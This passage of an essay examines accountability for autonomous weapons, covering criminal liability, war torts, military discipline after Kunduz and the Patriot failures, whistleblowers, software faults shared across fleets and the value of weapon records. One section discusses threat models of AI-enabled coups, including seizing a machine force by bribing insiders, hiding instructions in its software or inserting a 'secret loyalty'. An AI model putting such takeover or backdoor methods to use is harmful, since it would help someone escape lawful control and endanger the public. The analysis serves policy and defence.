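Philosophers disagree about whether that would be wrong. Robert Sparrow has argued that armies should not use these weapons because nobody could justly be held responsible for such a death. In his view, blaming the programmer or the commander would be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that responsibility matters less, morally, than whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly. By that test, it is wrong to use a drone that protects soldiers by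 putting villagers in more danger, even if a court can find someone to blame.

Dickinson describes another defense of criminal law, in which the legal scholar Jens Ohlin compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy. After Nuremberg, courts could convict leaders who committed crimes through an organization, even though its officials had some discretion. Ohlin thinks control over the organization mattered more than what each official intended. Dickinson doubts that commanders have this much control over complex weapons. A leader can dismiss a disobedient official, but a commander may not understand why a drone's software chose a target.

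Requiring a person to approve each target would give prosecutors someone to charge, but that person might not have had the mental state needed for a conviction. Mako cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets suggested by AI in an average of 20 seconds, with an error rate of 10 percent. An operator who has 20 seconds to check a target can honestly say that he trusted the machine. The officials who set that pace would bear more responsibility.

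### Making states pay

Crootof proposes that states pay for the harm they cause civilians in war through tort law, under which a court can order compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) argues that the law of armed conflict already has a gap, because no one is liable for harm that is unintended and lawful, however many civilians it kills. Under her proposal, states would compensate civilians whether or not the attack was lawful. She had earlier proposed war torts for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. Dickinson explains that Crootof would hold the state responsible because it can correct the weapon and afford the compensation.

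War torts would avoid the need to prove a guilty mind, and governments might resist them less than they resist criminal charges. The United States paid the families of passengers on the Iranian airliner without admitting legal responsibility. But Dickinson finds it unclear what war torts would add, since states are already responsible for their violations of the law of war. She also asks where victims would bring their claims. Only governments can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and immunity would block many suits in national courts.

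Human Rights Watch objects to a fund that would pay victims of autonomous weapons without asking who was at fault. Governments use such funds for people injured by vaccines, because vaccines benefit society. The organization doubts that many governments would do the same for autonomous weapons, and it thinks that compensation cannot replace blame and punishment.

Compensation may also cost governments too little to change how they fight. The airliner settlement came to about $249,000 for each of the 248 victims it covered. At that rate, six deaths on a bus would cost about $1.5 million, or roughly $3 million in today's money. That would be negligible to a government that asks for an extra $67 billion for a war. The payments would help victims' families more than they would protect other civilians from future drone attacks.

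### Discipline without a trial

Dickinson's main example of administrative accountability is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on October 3, 2015. An AC-130 gunship killed 42 people, including 24 patients. The crew had meant to attack a nearby site that insurgents controlled.

Military investigators found a series of mistakes. The aircraft had taken off early, before its crew received the list of protected sites. Its video link failed, so senior officers could not see what the crew saw. Insurgents fired at the aircraft, which threw off its targeting system. Troops on the ground confirmed the target without being able to see it. Officers who had both the list and the target's coordinates did not notice that the target was on the list.

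The investigators concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures from retraining to removal from command. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter also ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems. Human rights groups wanted prosecutions. Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticized the military for conducting the inquiry in secret and recommended a court of inquiry, which would have been public except when it heard classified evidence.

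The same approach could work after an autonomous weapon kills civilians, but there may be fewer people to discipline. The military could punish 16 people for Kunduz because investigators could describe what each had done wrong. If software had found the target, checked the no-strike list and fired, most of those people would not have been involved.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 show what may happen instead. In one, the system mistook a British aircraft for a missile, and a separate system that should have identified it as friendly also failed. An operator accepted the computer's answer, and the crew died. In another, the system detected a missile that did not exist. Unaware of this, the operators made the battery ready to fire while it was in automatic mode, and it shot down an American F-18. A panel of mostly civilian experts studied the failures and recommended changes in 2005, which Dickinson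 credits with prompting significant reforms. But Horowitz points out that nobody was personally accountable for the malfunction. This kind of inquiry can help fix a weapon, but it will probably disappoint victims who want someone to take the blame.

### Losses that leave nobody to mourn

The public rarely heard about contractors' deaths, but relatives of the dead could speak out. After insurgents killed four Blackwater guards in Fallujah in 2004, the guards' families sued the company, saying it had sent the men out without armored vehicles or enough people. Relatives told a House committee the same thing in February 2007. That September, the committee's staff reported that Blackwater had sent the team out without adequate preparation.

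A destroyed robot has no family to question the mission. *Excerpt from the Book*, a passage from Singer's *Wired for War*, describes a Navy chief who wrote home about his unit's loss of a 42-pound robot. His one comfort was that he did not have to write to a grieving mother.

American Scientist reports Singer's finding that soldiers often become strongly attached to their robots and grieve when the robots are blown up. It also reports that one soldier ran through gunfire for a robot's sake. But this grief stays within the unit, and no member of Congress has to explain a robot's loss to a constituent. Mueller's model cannot predict how the public will judge a war with no deaths on its own side.

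A good reply to this complaint is that nobody should want soldiers to die so that voters will pay attention. Other people could also speak for the dead. In October 2013, Rafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani schoolteacher, went to Washington with two of his children to describe the drone strike that had killed his mother, but only five members of Congress came to hear him.

Some people on the side using autonomous weapons would still die. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* reports that the Army hired Northrop Grumman to install and maintain C-RAM guns at forward bases in Afghanistan and Iraq. If an attack kills a technician at such a base, the military's count will not include his death. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce that side's deaths while increasing the share who are contractors, leaving contractors' families as the main people with a reason to complain.

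### Witnesses to abuse

The public learned about Abu Ghraib because a soldier reported his colleagues. Joseph Darby, an Army reservist at the prison, received discs of photographs from another guard, Charles Graner, that showed soldiers abusing prisoners. In January 2004 he gave them to Army investigators, and his evidence led to the courts-martial. He had asked to remain anonymous, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld named him at a televised hearing that May. Some people at home called him a traitor, and he and his wife moved away.

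Contractors have also reported wrongdoing by their colleagues. Ben Johnston, a DynCorp aircraft mechanic in Bosnia, told Army investigators that other employees were buying women and girls for sex. DynCorp fired him in 2000. Kathryn Bolkovac, an American police officer working for the company in a United Nations police mission there, reported that colleagues were involved in sex trafficking. DynCorp fired her in 2001. The next year, a British tribunal found that the company had dismissed her for speaking out, and DynCorp settled Johnston's lawsuit. None of the employees they accused faced a criminal trial.

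These cases show that wrongdoing is seldom punished unless it is exposed, and that exposure does not guarantee punishment. An autonomous weapon that receives an unlawful order will not take evidence to an investigator.

Machines would also leave witnesses with fewer abuses to report. Horowitz notes that soldiers sometimes commit war crimes out of rage or revenge, or make mistakes because they are tired, and that machines do not tire or, presumably, feel emotion. A drone would not have humiliated prisoners for fun. The remaining danger is an unlawful policy. A soldier's conscience matters most there, because a machine carrying out such a policy, unlike a guard who abuses a prisoner, would be following its rules.

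People who work on these systems can still object. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video with AI. The company decided not to renew it, though the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Daniel Hale helped locate people for drone strikes in Afghanistan while in the Air Force, and later worked for a contractor and gave secret documents about the strikes to a reporter. In 2021, a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Greater autonomy would leave fewer analysts like Hale watching the strikes.

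### Rulers whose forces cannot refuse

A soldier's refusal can also protect people from their own government. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the possibility that soldiers will refuse orders among the limits on traditional weapons, along with human speed and the fact that a person can control only one drone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how a dictator could remove the first limit by replacing his soldiers and police with machines that always obeyed him, which he could use to put down any uprising. Someone else might seize such a force by bribing insiders, hiding instructions in its software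 or hacking it. The danger could come from a foreign enemy, employees of the companies that built the machines, or a sitting leader who wanted to stay in power.

History only partly supports this worry, because rulers have often overcome soldiers' refusals. The Chinese army jailed Xu, and his old unit still took part in the killings in Beijing that June. Tens of thousands of Syrian soldiers deserted after 2011, but President Assad held on until 2024 with help from Russia, Iran and foreign militias. Hired foreigners are a partial precedent for machines because they also let a ruler do without soldiers who sympathize with the crowd. But foreigners can go home, and hired fighters can turn on the ruler who pays them, as Wagner did when it mutinied.

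Soldiers' independence has also helped to destroy democracies. Armies overthrew elected governments in Chile in 1973 and in Myanmar in 2021. Generals would find coups harder if machines obeyed only a lawful government. This protection would depend on who controlled the machines and who could change their instructions.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) separates two dangers. One is a coup, which needs people to seize power. The other, which the paper judges more likely, is that a leader already in office uses AI to tighten his hold, which requires no conspiracy among machines. The paper also draws on research finding that military units are more likely to comply when they see signs that one side is in control and expect others to support it. A ruler might therefore not need to replace his whole army, because a few thousand obedient drones on the streets could persuade human units that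 resistance was hopeless.

As a remedy, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* proposes that AI developers make their systems follow the law and refuse to assist coups. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. The rule against assisting coups would be easier to apply to an obvious crime, such as shooting at a parliament, than during a disputed election, when both sides say the law is with them.

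Commanders would also worry about a weapon that might disobey them in battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether a system that controls dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey as a person can and, if not, whether anyone should build it. It suggests that countries might even want their enemies to keep humans in control of their forces, because a person may show compassion.

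Dividing control is more practical. Large deployments at home could require approval from officials the president cannot dismiss, and separate units could use software from different suppliers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing power helps only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. For example, if one company can update all the drones, splitting command among several people does not protect against that company.

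### One fault in every copy

Suppose 1,000 guards each have a 1 percent chance of mistaking an ambulance for a threat. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 guards will make one, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 drones run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that it contains a fault that makes a drone attack ambulances. The average is again 10 drones, but there is a 99 percent chance that no drone has the fault and a 1 percent chance that all of them do.

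Real cases will fall between these extremes. Guards who share bad instructions can make the same mistake, as the convoys that rammed cars in Iraq showed, and two drones with identical software may respond differently to the same ambulance if they see it from different angles. Still, companies never had a thousand guards with identical judgment, so contracting offers only a weak precedent for errors that software repeats across many weapons.

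The Patriot provides a real example from 1991. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly, and so it lost about 0.000000095 of a second with every count. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error was

0.000000095 × 10 × 60 × 60 × 100 ≈ 0.34 seconds

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock had drifted by about a third of a second. A Scud missile travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the battery's radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

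Every battery with that software had the same fault. Israel had warned the Americans two weeks before the attack that the system became less accurate after long use, and programmers had finished a correction by February 16. The correction reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

A software fault shared by many weapons makes it easier, in one respect, to hold commanders accountable. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. If the software is identical, it should put him on notice about all of them. One guard's crime is weak evidence about his colleagues, but when a drone attacks a bus, every commander who hears of it has reason to suspect his own drones if they run the same software. If he keeps using them without an inquiry, a court could more easily find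 that he had reason to know they might attack unlawfully.

This works only if the military reports every serious mistake to all units with the same software, and to other countries that have bought it. Human Rights Watch also asks whether one kind of mistake gives notice of another. A drone that confuses buses with launchers may be just as bad at judging whether an attack would kill too many bystanders, but a court would probably want more evidence than that.

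### What machines' records could prove

Machines could be easier to investigate than people in some respects. A guard can lie, forget or agree on a story with his colleagues. Prosecutors could also generally use a drone's log without the kind of dispute over compelled testimony that nearly ended the Nisour Square case.

Video shows what the drone did, but files on the people who tested and deployed it could also supply some of the missing evidence about whether anyone had a guilty mind, by showing what they knew.

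| Record | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Video and sensor data from the attack | What the weapon could detect |
| Software version and settings | Whether the weapon matched the approved design, and who changed it |
| Orders and operators' commands | What people told the weapon to do, and whether they tried to stop it |
| Test results, including failures | Which risks officials and the company knew about |
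| Reports of earlier mistakes | When a commander had reason to investigate |

Even extensive testing cannot rule out rare mistakes. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 perfect tests, it might still make one mistake in every 1,000 decisions. If the fleet examined 100,000 vehicles, that would mean up to 100 wrongful attacks. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the war, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

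Many autonomous drones explode when they hit the target, destroying any attack records they have not already sent elsewhere. Armies often want autonomy because the enemy is jamming their signals, so the attacks that most need a record may be the hardest to record. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work from wreckage. A protected recorder like an airliner's would help, but it would add cost and weight to a weapon whose main advantage is its low price. If it had a signal, a drone could instead send one image and its target score just before impact.

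Even with a complete recording, investigators could replay the attack only if the company had kept the exact version of the software that was running that day.

Companies and military units would therefore have to save the records automatically, before anything went wrong, and store a copy where neither could alter it. They would also have to keep the records for decades, because cases like the one against CACI can take that long. After a suspected unlawful killing, an investigator outside the unit's chain of command would need a security clearance, the power to demand every record in the table, and permission to run the software.

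Prosecutors and defendants would need the same evidence. In American criminal cases, a judge can already replace secret documents with summaries if the trial remains fair. No equivalent law covers civil suits, and the government can end one by showing that a trial would expose state secrets, as happened when the families of the *Stark*'s sailors sued. Unless Congress created a similar procedure for civil cases, the records could help to convict a commander, but the bus passenger's family could not use them in a lawsuit.
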